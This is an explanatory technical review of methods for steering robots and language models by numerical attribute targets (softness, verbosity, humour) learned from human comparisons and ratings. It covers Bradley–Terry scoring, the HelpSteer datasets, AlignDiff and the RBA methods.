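# Steering trained agents through attribute targets learned from human judgments

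## What does it mean to steer an agent by attribute targets?

Steering by attribute targets means controlling an artificial agent, such as a robot, a game character or a language model, by specifying how much of an attribute its behaviour should have. An attribute is a property that people have a word for and that behaviour can show to a greater or lesser degree, such as speed, softness, humour or verbosity. The value a user asks for is the target, and several such values together make a target vector.

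The owner of a two-legged household robot that already walks well may want it to walk more softly and take smaller steps at night, when people are asleep. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) uses this case to motivate its method. Similarly, the user of a language-model assistant that gives accurate but long and rather dry answers may want shorter answers with some humour, but not too much. Both people could compare two samples of behaviour and pick the softer or funnier one, but neither could write a formula for softness or humour.

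Ordinary products now have simple controls of this sort. In December 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists the choices for a characteristic such as warmth as More, Default and Less. Most of the research is aimed at finer control, using a numerical scale with many positions.

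### Policies, rewards and human feedback

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action. In current systems, the rule is usually a neural network that takes in the state of the world (joint angles and the position of the furniture, for example) and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is a recorded stretch of the resulting behaviour, such as a few seconds of walking. Wolfe's *REINFORCE* applies the same terms to language models, where the model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and the complete answer is a trajectory. Text is simpler in that the effect of each action is predictable, since each word the model produces is added to the end of the text, whereas a robot's foot may slip.

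OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes reward as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many attempts to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Someone has to decide what earns reward. In a game, the score is often enough, but there is no such score for how helpful an answer is.

For language models, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. People write example answers to prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them word by word. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses human opinion in place of the missing score. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give preferred answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning trains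 the policy to produce answers that score highly. Practitioners use the term RLHF loosely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it within a wider family of preference fine-tuning methods, some of which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose an annotator prefers a short, dry answer to a long, funny one. The label records this preference but not whether length or humour decided it. A reward model trained on thousands of these labels learns an average trade-off between brevity and humour, and training then builds that trade-off into the policy. A user who wants a different trade-off has no setting to change.

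Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, criticize RLHF for treating human preference as one-dimensional and for aligning the model with implicit values that users cannot control once the model is running. They give the example of characters in video games. A toxic answer is nearly always a bad one, but a writer who wants a convincing villain may need a model that can produce it on request. A single ranking of answers from worse to better cannot serve both that writer and a help desk.

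A designer who writes the reward by hand avoids the merging by choosing each term and its weight, but this works only for what the designer can specify. Guan and colleagues give the example of the simulated humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks. Its reward carefully combines explicit factors such as moving speed and control force. An agent that maximises this reward runs at the required speed but looks nothing like a person running. Softness is even harder to specify than speed because it is a property of a whole movement and can't be judged from any single moment.

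That argument needs qualifying, because Guan and colleagues scored softness in their own experiments with a hard-coded measure. An expert can evidently write some formula for softness for a simulated walker. The robot's owner probably cannot, and the expert's formula may not match what the people sleeping upstairs consider soft.

Attribute targets combine explicit instructions with a learned model. The user states which quality to adjust, in which direction, and how much of it they want. The model handles what people can't spell out, such as what a soft walk looks like and how to keep it natural.

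A user could instead tell the assistant what they want. Current language models can follow an instruction like "Be brief and a little funny", but words are an imprecise way to specify how brief to be. The instruction also shares a channel with everything else in the prompt. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this sharing is why later text can override an instruction, whether an attacker wrote that text or it built up over a long conversation. The case for a separate control is stronger for robots. Guan and colleagues surveyed systems that turn verbal descriptions into animated motion and found no fine-grained control over the strength of a single attribute.

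### The common pipeline

The methods differ a good deal in their details, but most of them follow the same four steps.

1. People judge samples of behaviour on one attribute at a time. They watch two clips and say which walk is softer, or they read an answer and rate its humour. Nobody asks them which sample they like better.
2. A network learns from these judgments to estimate how strongly the attribute is present in any sample. This network is the attribute model. It can then attach values to a much larger dataset that no person has rated, a procedure known as relabelling.
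3. The developers make the agent follow targets. Often they train an attribute-conditioned policy, which receives the target vector as an extra input. Alternatively, they learn a reward that is highest when the behaviour matches the target, or they leave the trained network as it is and adjust its workings while it runs.
4. A user sets the targets, looks at what the agent does, and revises them.

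For the robot, Guan and colleagues give the example of a target vector with −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size. The agent should then walk in a way that the attribute model scores at about −1.5 for softness. For the assistant, Dong and colleagues write the targets as text, with a whole number from 0 to 9 beside each attribute name, such as humour or toxicity. In both cases, the steering error is the distance between the requested values and those measured from the agent's behaviour.

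Training with a reward pushes the agent to score as high as possible, whereas an agent given a target should match it. If the target for humour is 3, an answer that scores 8 fails, even if the jokes are good.

People are involved only at the start and end of this pipeline. In between, both the agent's training and its measured steering error depend on the attribute model. If that model measures slowness instead of softness, the agent will learn to be slow, and its steering error will still be low.

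### Where the idea came from

The first step came from computer vision, not from work on agents. Programs at the time labelled image attributes as present or absent, so a face was either smiling or not smiling. In *Relative Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) observed that many faces are somewhere in between, and that people label these faces inconsistently. Asking people to rate the strength of a smile does not obviously help, because they must then agree on what each rating means. Parikh and Grauman expected people to agree much more when comparing two faces, as in "Is he smiling more than she is?"

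They therefore learned one ranking function per attribute from comparisons. The function is a weighted sum, r(x) = w · x, where x is the image's visual features and w is the learned weights. If image i shows more of the attribute than image j, w · x<sub>i</sub> should be larger than w · x<sub>j</sub>. If the two images show it about equally, their scores should be similar. Finding weights that satisfy as many of these conditions as possible is computationally intractable, so the method allows violations and penalises them by their squared size. The learned function assigns a real number to any new image.

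The scores also let a person describe a category that was missing from the training images. If the person says that an unfamiliar animal is furrier than a giraffe and less furry than a rabbit, the program places it halfway between the average scores for giraffes and rabbits. On 2,688 outdoor scenes and 800 photographs of faces, this worked better than the same procedure with yes-or-no attributes. The comparisons were fairly coarse because Parikh and Grauman ordered whole categories, so every photograph of one celebrity was ranked the same way against every photograph of another.

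A ranking function can measure behavior but not control it. Steering also needs a policy that takes the desired outcome as an input, and several versions of this idea appeared in 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed feeding rewards in as commands, such as "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) concurrently developed a closely related method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* and gave perhaps the clearest explanation of why it should work. A clumsy trajectory is a poor example of how to get a high reward, but it shows exactly how to get the reward it got. If the policy receives the reward as an input during training, ordinary supervised learning can therefore use every recorded trajectory as a correct example.

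Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Given a state s, a desired return d and a number of steps h, look up all recorded segments that started in s, lasted h steps and earned d in total. The probability of an action a is the share of those segments that began with a:

B(a, s, d, h) = N<sub>a</sub>(s, d, h) / N(s, d, h)

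In their toy example, one action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a further step with a reward of −1, while another gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent told to earn 1 in one step should take the second action, and an agent told to earn 1 in two steps should take the first. Real problems have too many states to look up, so a neural network learns to approximate the ratio. As the agent acts, it subtracts the reward already earned from the command and counts down the steps left.

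They then tested whether a trained agent responds to the command. On LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, they asked one agent for a range of returns and averaged 100 episodes per request. Requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98. This is a strong result, but correlation doesn't measure how close the returns were to the requests. An agent that delivered exactly half of every request would still score 1. Some agents also failed to produce very low returns on request. Training had kept only the best trajectories found so far, so the agents had seen poor ones only early on.

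An attribute-conditioned policy's network may also fail to use the target, a problem both groups encountered. When Srivastava and colleagues appended the command to the other inputs, results varied wildly from run to run. Kumar and colleagues got substantially better results when they multiplied the network's internal signals by the target, which makes the target's influence hard to avoid. They reported that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

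Schmidhuber's commands could already be vectors, with separate entries for time, energy or even "pain" from a robot's sensors. Every entry was a quantity that came from the environment or the robot's own hardware. None came from human judgment, which is needed for attributes such as softness that no sensor measures.

Language models have also been steered by explicit attributes, a practice that Castillo and colleagues trace back to Ficler and Goldberg in 2017. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did it at scale, with a model of 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code in front of each training passage, so that the model learned the probability of each next word given both the preceding words and the code. With the same opening words, "A knife", the code for horror produced a frightened narrator and the code for reviews produced a satisfied customer.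 The codes were easy to obtain because they were based on the source of the text, such as a website, a discussion forum or a collection of books, but they more often named a source than the degree of some quality. The closest thing to a scale was the star rating in the code for product reviews, which measures how much a customer liked the product and little about the prose.

In 2022, Relative Behavioral Attributes combined the two approaches for simulated robots and vehicles, using rankings of behaviour clips instead of photographs. SteerLM did something similar for language models a year later, starting from human ratings of answers. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained policies on many altered versions of one reward, recomputed from the same stored experience, and found that the policies could shift towards related objectives without further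 training. Castillo and colleagues introduced the control signal during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from raw text. Neither of these takes its scale from people's comparisons of behaviour, so they are better evidence on whether agents can follow targets than on whether the targets mean anything to a user.

The first question to ask of the evidence is whether a target measures the attribute it is named for, and a low steering error doesn't establish this. Guan and colleagues, for instance, used synthetic clips and judged success with hard-coded measures. Their results show that an agent can follow a scale, but not whether a person trying to sleep would call the result soft.

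Dong and colleagues used seven attributes with ten levels each, which allows ten million combinations of targets, while the human-rated dataset they started from has about 48,800 conversations. Many of these combinations are surely useless, but a user who asks for a short, funny, entirely inoffensive answer may well be asking for one that training never contained. The agent then has to work out what the individual targets imply together.

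The remaining question is whether attribute targets help people oversee an agent. A person who has asked a robot for a certain softness can compare its behaviour with that numerical target as it runs, and could in principle notice when the two differ. Experiments with human participants are needed to find out whether people do notice, and whether the number helps them more than simply watching the robot would.

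## How do human judgments become a numerical scale?

Attribute models are trained on human comparisons, such as which of two robots walks more softly, or human ratings, such as 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. Robotics researchers mostly collect comparisons, while SteerLM and its successors use ratings. Both methods produce a number for each attribute, but a number derived from comparisons doesn't mean the same thing as one derived from ratings.

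### Collecting the judgments

For *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023; a different team from SteerLM's) hired 100 crowd workers to compare clips of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Workers watched pairs of clips, each about three seconds long, and chose left, right or equal for every attribute on a list. The walker's list had speed, stride, torso height, preference for one leg over the other, and "humanness", or resemblance to human movement. The team gathered 4,000 labels per robot. It also used scripts to generate labels from the simulator's record of speed and height, but it had no formula for humanness, so only people could label that.

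In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators scored language model answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Written guidelines defined every level of every attribute. The dataset has 37,120 rated answers. The team preferred ratings to comparisons partly because ratings scale better. Four answers to a prompt need four ratings, or six comparisons to cover every pair. Ten answers need ten ratings or 45 comparisons. The advantage is smaller when annotators don't compare every pair, and the AlignDiff workers saw only a small sample of the possible pairs.

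The instructions to workers matter as much as the format. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) released 4,000 attribute comparisons for the walker, along with the definitions that workers followed. Stride is defined as the greatest distance between the robot's feet, but workers also had to mark a robot as weaker in stride if it fell, shook or stood unsteadily. A robot that topples over with its legs wide apart therefore gets a low stride label. An attribute model trained on these labels learns a scale that mixes stride with stability.

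### From choices to scores

A comparison is only a choice between two clips, and an attribute model needs a score for each one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Suppose that every clip has some positive strength, and that the chance of people choosing it is its share of the pair's total strength. A clip of strength 3 then beats a clip of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the model takes the exponential of the network's score z as the strength. For one attribute and two clips i and j, this gives

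P(i shows more than j) = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(z<sub>i</sub>) + exp(z<sub>j</sub>)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>)))

Suppose one walk has a softness score of 1.2 and another has 0.2. The exponentials are about 3.32 and 1.22, so the probability that a person calls the first walk softer is 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.73. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores would give 0.5. Ordinary RLHF uses the same formula to predict which clip a person prefers. Guan and colleagues instead asked people which clip shows more of a named attribute.

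Training infers the unknown scores from people's choices. The network assigns a score to each clip, and the formula turns the scores into a probability for each choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first walk and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons. An "equal" label counts as half a vote for each clip, which moves their scores closer together.

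If 73 people in 100 call the first walk softer, the best-fitting gap between the two walks' scores is about 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people can tell the walks apart, which is not quite the same as how different they are. For example, a walk that is slightly but unmistakably faster than another can get a much higher score for speed.

When everyone agrees on a comparison, no finite gap between the two clips' scores fits best, because widening it always lowers the penalty. Guan and colleagues limited every clip's score to between −20 and 20 to keep the arithmetic stable. The problem is worst with scripted labels, since a script that compares exact speeds is always consistent. Such labels establish the order of the clips very well, but the spacing between their scores depends largely on the network's design and on how long training runs.

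### What a value on the scale means

The formula uses only the difference between scores. If the two walks scored 11.2 and 10.2 instead of 1.2 and 0.2, the prediction would still be 0.73. Because adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, the comparisons can't establish a zero point, and without one it is meaningless to call one walk twice as soft as another. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

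The raw scores also mean little to a user. In one of Guan and colleagues' trials, the target for step size had reached 18.51. Users only asked for more or less of an attribute, and a search procedure found the numerical target.

Other systems convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues use the lowest and highest scores in the data:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

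The normalized score places a walk on a scale from the least soft clip in the dataset (0) to the softest (1), so it depends on which clips those are. If the raw scores run from −2 to 6, a walk that scores 0 gets (0 + 2) / 8 = 0.25. If the clips above 2 are removed, leaving 2 as the highest score, the same walk gets (0 + 2) / 4 = 0.5. A target of 0.5 therefore means the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in that dataset, not half as soft as the softest clip.

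Leg preference shows how this can mislead. Its natural middle is a normal walk that favours neither leg, and the AlignDiff questionnaire described a value near 0.5 to evaluators as using both legs together. Under the formula above, a normal walk lands on 0.5 only if its score happens to fall halfway between those of the most left-legged and most right-legged walks in the dataset.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the dataset's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A single odd clip therefore has less influence than it would on a scale set by the extremes. In a task where a robot puts toast on a plate, one example prompt lists speed at 0.5 and hygiene at −2.1, which describes an attempt somewhat faster than average and much less hygienic. But the method also adds the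 robot's own attempts to the dataset from round to round, so as the robot gets faster, a speed of 0 comes to represent a faster attempt.

The missing zero point causes a further problem for language models. Annotators usually compare only answers to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the scores for each prompt can therefore shift by a different constant without changing any prediction. An answer that scores 4 for one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 for another. This affects robot clips less, as long as chains of comparisons connect them all.

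Ratings avoid the shifting because the guidelines tie each number to a description. Wang and colleagues make this argument for their own dataset, and it is a good one. One weakness of ratings is that they order the levels without guaranteeing equal steps between them. The difference between 0 and 1 for verbosity may be larger or smaller than that between 3 and 4, but a model trained to minimise the squared error treats them as equal.

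The anchors also don't hold perfectly across datasets. Between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the average answer grew from 497 to 1,493 characters, while the average verbosity rating rose only from 1.53 to 2.00. The prompts also changed, which may explain part of this. With the new data, the developers got better answers by lowering their default targets for both complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2.

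### Four designs for the attribute model

Guan and colleagues' network scores one state at a time, and the clip's score is the sum:

z(clip, attribute) = f(s<sub>1</sub>, attribute) + f(s<sub>2</sub>, attribute) + … + f(s<sub>T</sub>, attribute)

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state at step t, and f is the network. Adding the outputs is simple and works for clips of any length, but the total doesn't depend on the order of the states. The network therefore can't detect a rhythm or a sudden change unless each state already contains some information about it. The total also depends on the clip's length. If every state of a steady walk contributes 0.1, then 100 states score 10 and 150 states of the same walk score 15.

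For AlignDiff, Dong and colleagues criticised this design as short-sighted and replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network that underlies most language models. The transformer reads the whole clip together with one extra learned input. The output at that extra position summarises the clip, and a final layer turns this summary into one number per attribute. The network can in principle respond to the order and timing of movements, but its list of attributes is fixed, so adding an attribute requires a new output and more training.

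The criticism is sound in theory, but the summed scores did well in Guan and colleagues' tests. The scores rose with hard-coded measures of the same attributes, sometimes almost linearly, even for very strong and very weak examples. Those tests used attributes that a formula could approximate, and humanness would be a harder test for a score that sums separate moments.

SteerLM's attribute model is a language model that reads the prompt and the answer and writes out the ratings as text. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues kept the language model but replaced the written ratings with a numerical output for each attribute, and found that this worked better. One likely reason is that a language model learns "3" and "4" as separate words, so when the label is 3, ordinary word-by-word training penalizes writing 4 as much as writing 0. With a numerical output, the penalty is smaller for a near miss,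 and the prediction can also fall between levels, such as 2.6.

Torne and colleagues made the attribute's name part of the input. Their model, built on a network pretrained on images and text, receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?" followed by camera images of the robot's attempt. The clip's score is again a sum over steps, but the network now uses all the images so far at each step.

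Because the model takes words as input, it can pool judgments that people describe differently, such as "speed", "fast" and "efficient". Guan and colleagues had already tried sentence descriptions in place of attribute numbers, but with a short fixed list. A model that accepts any phrase will also score phrases that no annotator judged, and users can't identify these from the score alone. In their simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues went back to a separate output for each attribute, so their evidence for the language version comes from the real robot.

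### How many labels, and how good?

Guan and colleagues found that about 200 labelled clips were enough to learn two attributes at once. Labelling them by hand would take more work than the number of clips suggests, because the labels include the order of the clips. A complete ordering of 200 clips contains 19,900 pairs, and a person who sorted them by comparing two at a time would need at least 1,245 comparisons per attribute. Labelling took little effort in the experiments because the clips were synthetic.

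Dong and colleagues tested AlignDiff with different numbers of scripted labels for the hopper's speed and jump height. They scored each version by the area under a curve that shows how often the robot came within various distances of its target, so a larger area is better. The area was 0.628 with 10,000 labels, 0.621 with 2,000, and 0.526 with 500. The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs, so a few thousand comparisons seem to be enough for two simple attributes when the labels contain no mistakes. People make mistakes, so they may need to supply more labels. The area is also calculated from the attribute model's own estimates, which are treated as correct, so it tests the model's accuracy only indirectly.

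Torne and colleagues collected several judgments from each viewing. In the toast task, annotators wrote their own attributes before judging, and 295 pairs of videos yielded 1,477 judgments under 41 different labels, or about five per pair. Collecting each judgment was 1.85 times as fast as asking for a single overall preference, because the viewing time was spread over several questions. A pair with five judgments still took longer than a pair with one. In the shorts-folding task, annotators first focused on whether each fold happened at all and, as the robot improved, on wrinkles and alignment.

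Agreement between annotators is harder to establish. In HelpSteer, only one person rated each answer, so nobody can calculate agreement for its labels. Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.383, but for volunteers who ranked the answers of finished models by helpfulness. In Uni-RLHF, workers reached 98% agreement with experts after receiving worked examples and after a filter had removed unreliable labels. However, they were judging which of two cars drove better overall, so the result is not evidence that people agree about stride or humanness.

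HelpSteer2 has the best data on this question. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which gave the ratings some of the benefit of a comparison. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighting makes a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

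| Attribute | Initial ratings | After better guidelines and checks | After final filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Some of the improvement came from making the task clearer, for example by explaining how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The rest came from selection. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and finally dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In total, it excluded about half of all annotations. The 0.791 figure covers only the ratings that remained, so two new annotators would probably agree less.

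Of the attributes in this list, users are most likely to want to adjust complexity and verbosity, and agreement on these two remained modest. Agreement on coherence was also low, perhaps partly because kappa tends to be low when ratings hardly vary. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of taste as well as carelessness. Filtering out strong disagreements makes the attribute model steadier, but it also removes the cases in which two users would want different things from the same word.

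### Relabelling

AlignDiff's hopper data contains 5 million time steps, enough for 50,000 clips of 100 steps, the length that workers saw. There are only 4,000 human labels, so AlignDiff relabels the data with the attribute model's estimates, and the policy trains on them as if they were measurements.

Relabelling can also combine datasets labelled for different attributes. Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations rated by volunteers, has labels for humour and creativity, which HelpSteer lacks, but none for correctness or verbosity, which HelpSteer has. Wang and colleagues trained one attribute model on both datasets, covering nine attributes, and used it to label the Open Assistant conversations.

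Those conversations already had some human ratings, but replacing them with a model's predictions can improve the labels. A strict annotator may give an answer 2 for humour where a lenient one would give it 4. A network trained on thousands of ratings has no information about which annotator would rate a new answer, so it learns to predict something close to the average, 3. If individual ratings are typically off by one point, and the network in effect averages 25 ratings of similar answers, the typical error falls to about 0.2 points.

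The calculation works only if the errors are independent. If most annotators mistake length for correctness, averaging preserves the mistake. Averaging also pulls the estimates towards the middle of the scale, so the relabelled dataset used to train the policy contains fewer extreme values than the human ratings did.

An attribute model's errors affect many more clips than one person's do. A careless worker mislabels a few clips, but a model that overestimates the softness of slow walks does so for every slow walk in the dataset, and relabelling more clips with it only repeats the error. Disagreement among the human labels might have revealed the problem, but after relabelling each clip has a single number, which doesn't record any disagreement.

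The risk grows when the new data differs from what people judged. The HelpSteer2 annotators had no programming expertise, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts that contained code. They then used the resulting attribute model to label 100,000 conversations from another collection, some of which came from a set of programming problems. The model therefore scored the correctness of answers to programming questions, even though its HelpSteer2 training had excluded such questions.

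## How do robots and simulated agents learn to follow targets?

An attribute model only scores behaviour, such as the softness of a walk, so developers still have to train the robot to produce behaviour with the score a user requests. Some methods require developers to optimise the robot's behaviour again whenever the target changes. Others train a network that takes the target as an input, so a new target requires no further training.

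### Targets and weights

Many systems that adapt to people's preferences use weights instead of targets. The agent maximises a weighted sum of attributes, where each weight sets how much an attribute counts relative to the others. A target sets how much of an attribute the behaviour should have, and some behaviours can be produced only with targets.

Suppose a robot can walk in only three ways, with these scores for speed and softness:

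- a run: (1, 0)
- a creep: (0, 1)
- an ordinary walk: (0.4, 0.4)

If speed has weight w between 0 and 1 and softness has weight 1 − w, the run scores w, the creep scores 1 − w, and the ordinary walk scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w), which equals 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the ordinary walk. A target of (0.4, 0.4) does select it, and so does a target of (0.5, 0.5), because the ordinary walk is 0.14 away from that point and the other two are 0.71 away.

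A robot that ran half the time and crept the other half would average 0.5 on both attributes, so a defender of weights could argue that the ordinary walk is a poor compromise. However, people asleep upstairs would still hear the robot whenever it ran.

Weights are an awkward control even when they can select an intermediate behavior. If the ordinary walk scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest weighted score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 would have no effect, but moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 would turn the walk into a run.

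Weights work better than targets when more of an attribute is always better. Someone who wants as few collisions as possible has no particular number in mind, and a robot that matched a safety target of 0.7 would be less safe than it could be. Targets also work badly when the user doesn't know what is possible. In the original example, a request for (1, 1) selects the ordinary walk, the nearest option at a distance of 0.85, although the user might have preferred the run.

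In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated household robot to follow weights on five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety. They wrote a reward formula for each objective. At the start of every training episode, their program drew random weights that added up to 1, gave them to the policy as an input, and used them to combine the five rewards into one. After 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, a single policy could take any set of weights without further training. In a simpler example with three objectives, a robot that must find something without waking a child gets a weight of 0 for time, 0.3 for exploration and 0.7 for safety. For a user in a hurry, the weight is 1 for time and 0 for the other two.

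Changing the weights shifted the robot's behaviour in the expected direction, but it also had side effects. The normalised safety score rose from 0.77 with equal weights to 0.83 when safety counted four times as much as each other objective. However, the robot also explored much less, and it found the object it was looking for in 50% of trials instead of 60%. A user who raises the safety weight can't tell from its value how safe the robot will become or how much less it will explore.

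Hwang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and estimated the weights from a demonstration, comparisons or a written instruction, so users didn't have to pick the weights themselves. Comparisons worked best when people judged small groups of trajectories, each group produced with one set of weights. After 25 comparisons between groups of two, the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.935 to weights chosen by experts, where 1 means identical proportions. Fifty comparisons between single trajectories gave only 0.358. The estimates depend on the stated assumption that each person's preference is a fixed weighted sum of the objectives, which would mean that nobody could prefer the ordinary walk in the example above.

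### Rewarding closeness to a target

Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so the obvious way to make an agent match a target is to reward it for getting closer. Guan and colleagues did this with a method called RBA-Global. The attribute model turns any clip into a vector of scores, one per attribute. A second network takes the current state and the target vector and gives the agent a reward at every step. It is trained so that a clip's total reward is higher the closer its scores are to the target.

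The second network needs no new human labels. A program draws three clips at random, uses the scores of one as the target, and labels whichever of the other two is closer to it as the better clip. For example, if the target is −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, clip A with scores (−1.0, 2.0) is 0.5 away and clip B with scores (−1.5, 4.0) is 2.0 away, so A is labeled better. If the target for step size were 3.8, B would be. The network learns from many such labels through the Bradley–Terry formula, with "closer to the target" in place of "softer".

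Measuring the distance only once the clip is over and using that as the reward would give the agent one number for a long series of movements, with no indication of which movements helped. Guan and colleagues note that such a reward is usually hard to optimise. They also considered giving the target directly to a policy, but preferred to learn a reward because other optimisation methods can use it too, and because earlier results suggested that learning the reward before the policy is more robust.

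The method measures distance in raw scores, which implicitly gives more weight to attributes with wider score ranges. If step size has scores from −15 to 15 and softness has scores from −3 to 3, a moderate error in step size counts for more than the largest possible error in softness. A user who cares mostly about softness cannot correct this.

A binary search turns users' requests for more or less of an attribute into a target. Suppose the softness scores in the dataset run from −8 to 8. The agent first shows the user its walk at a softness of 0. If the user wants a softer walk, the right value must lie between 0 and 8, so the agent tries 4. If that is too soft, it tries 2. Each answer halves the remaining range, so four answers shrink it from 16 points to 1. However, one mistaken answer discards the half that contains the right value.

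Guan and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains with nine attributes in total:

- a two-legged walker, with step size and softness
- a robot arm, with speed and instability
- a car changing lanes, with sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind
- a snake, with speed, compression of the body and width of its bends

The experiments used 20 target behaviours in each domain, none of which appeared in the dataset. A trial succeeded if the agent came close enough to the target on hard-coded measures. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten bands. RBA-Global was compared with ordinary preference learning, which has no attributes and infers what the user wants by asking which of two clips is better. Each trial allowed up to 500 answers. The table gives the success rate and the average number of answers in successful trials. It also includes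 RBA-Local, a variant that edits behaviour in small steps.

| Domain | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Ordinary preference learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 100%, 3.8 answers | 95%, 5.5 answers | 100%, 85 answers |
| Robot arm | 100%, 2.8 answers | 70%, 12.2 answers | 60%, 160 answers |
| Lane change | 95%, 4.0 answers | 70%, 7.1 answers | 100%, 162 answers |
| Snake | 85%, 4.2 answers | 55%, 6.5 answers | 5%, no average |

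RBA-Global needed about as few answers as repeated halving predicts, since three halvings can single out one band in eight. This greatly reduces the user's work, but the developers had already collected about 200 labelled clips and their orderings, while ordinary preference learning started from scratch each time. For a single user, the total effort could well be greater with RBA-Global. It saves effort overall when many users share the same attribute model.

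The answers were easier for the search to use than real people's answers would be. For the walker, a script stood in for the user and rated softness by how fast the feet moved and landed. Guan and colleagues report no human participants in the other domains either. The search therefore never had to recover from the mistakes a person might make by getting tired, changing their mind or confusing softness with slowness.

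In a stricter test, with bands five to ten times narrower, RBA-Global succeeded in 55% to 80% of trials after seven or eight answers on average, compared with 5% to 35% for ordinary preference learning. A robot that usually gets within one-eighth of the range can still miss a precise request quite often.

Failures were more common near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one trial, the search raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the agent's steps did not get longer, so the search got stuck. Guan and colleagues trace these failures mainly to the reward network, since the attribute model scored even extreme clips accurately. The reward network has to learn a different ordering of clips for every possible target, while the attribute model learns only one per attribute.

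The agent failed because it hadn't learned to take longer steps. The scale was still meaningful at 18.62, and the attribute model could have detected that the steps were too short.

### Editing a behaviour in small steps

RBA-Local's reward network receives a clip the agent has just shown, the name or index of an attribute, and a direction, such as "softer", so the method needs no scores or targets. The network should give the highest reward to a clip that changes that attribute slightly but noticeably and everything else as little as possible.

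Developers train the program on pairs of clips in which one is a slightly softer, or faster, version of the other. The program compares each modified clip with randomly chosen ones, most of which differ from the original too much, too little or in the wrong respect. About 200 pairs were enough for two attributes. These pairs are harder to collect than ordinary rankings because someone has to find clips that differ in only one respect, and Guan and colleagues concede that people may disagree about how small a minimal change should be.

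RBA-Local is attractive because its list of attributes can keep growing. It handles one attribute at a time, and in principle a single large network could learn to edit any property that has a name. RBA-Global needs a target for every attribute it covers, so each new attribute makes its input longer.

It performed worse, however. On the robot arm, it needed 12 answers, compared with three for RBA-Global, partly because it can only approach a distant target in small steps. It sometimes returned the clip it had started from, for example when the scripted user wanted a softer movement from a walker that was already taking very long steps. Describing the attributes in words instead of by number raised its success rate in three of the four domains, though with 20 trials per domain these differences are uncertain.

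Users of RBA-Local also can't calculate a steering error, because they don't request a specific value. Someone who asks for "softer" can see only whether the next clip is softer.

### Planning towards a target

These methods both change the reward, so each new request gives the agent a new optimisation problem. Dong and colleagues designed AlignDiff to avoid solving a new problem each time. They trained one network on behaviour from across the whole range of each attribute, so a new target changes only the network's input.

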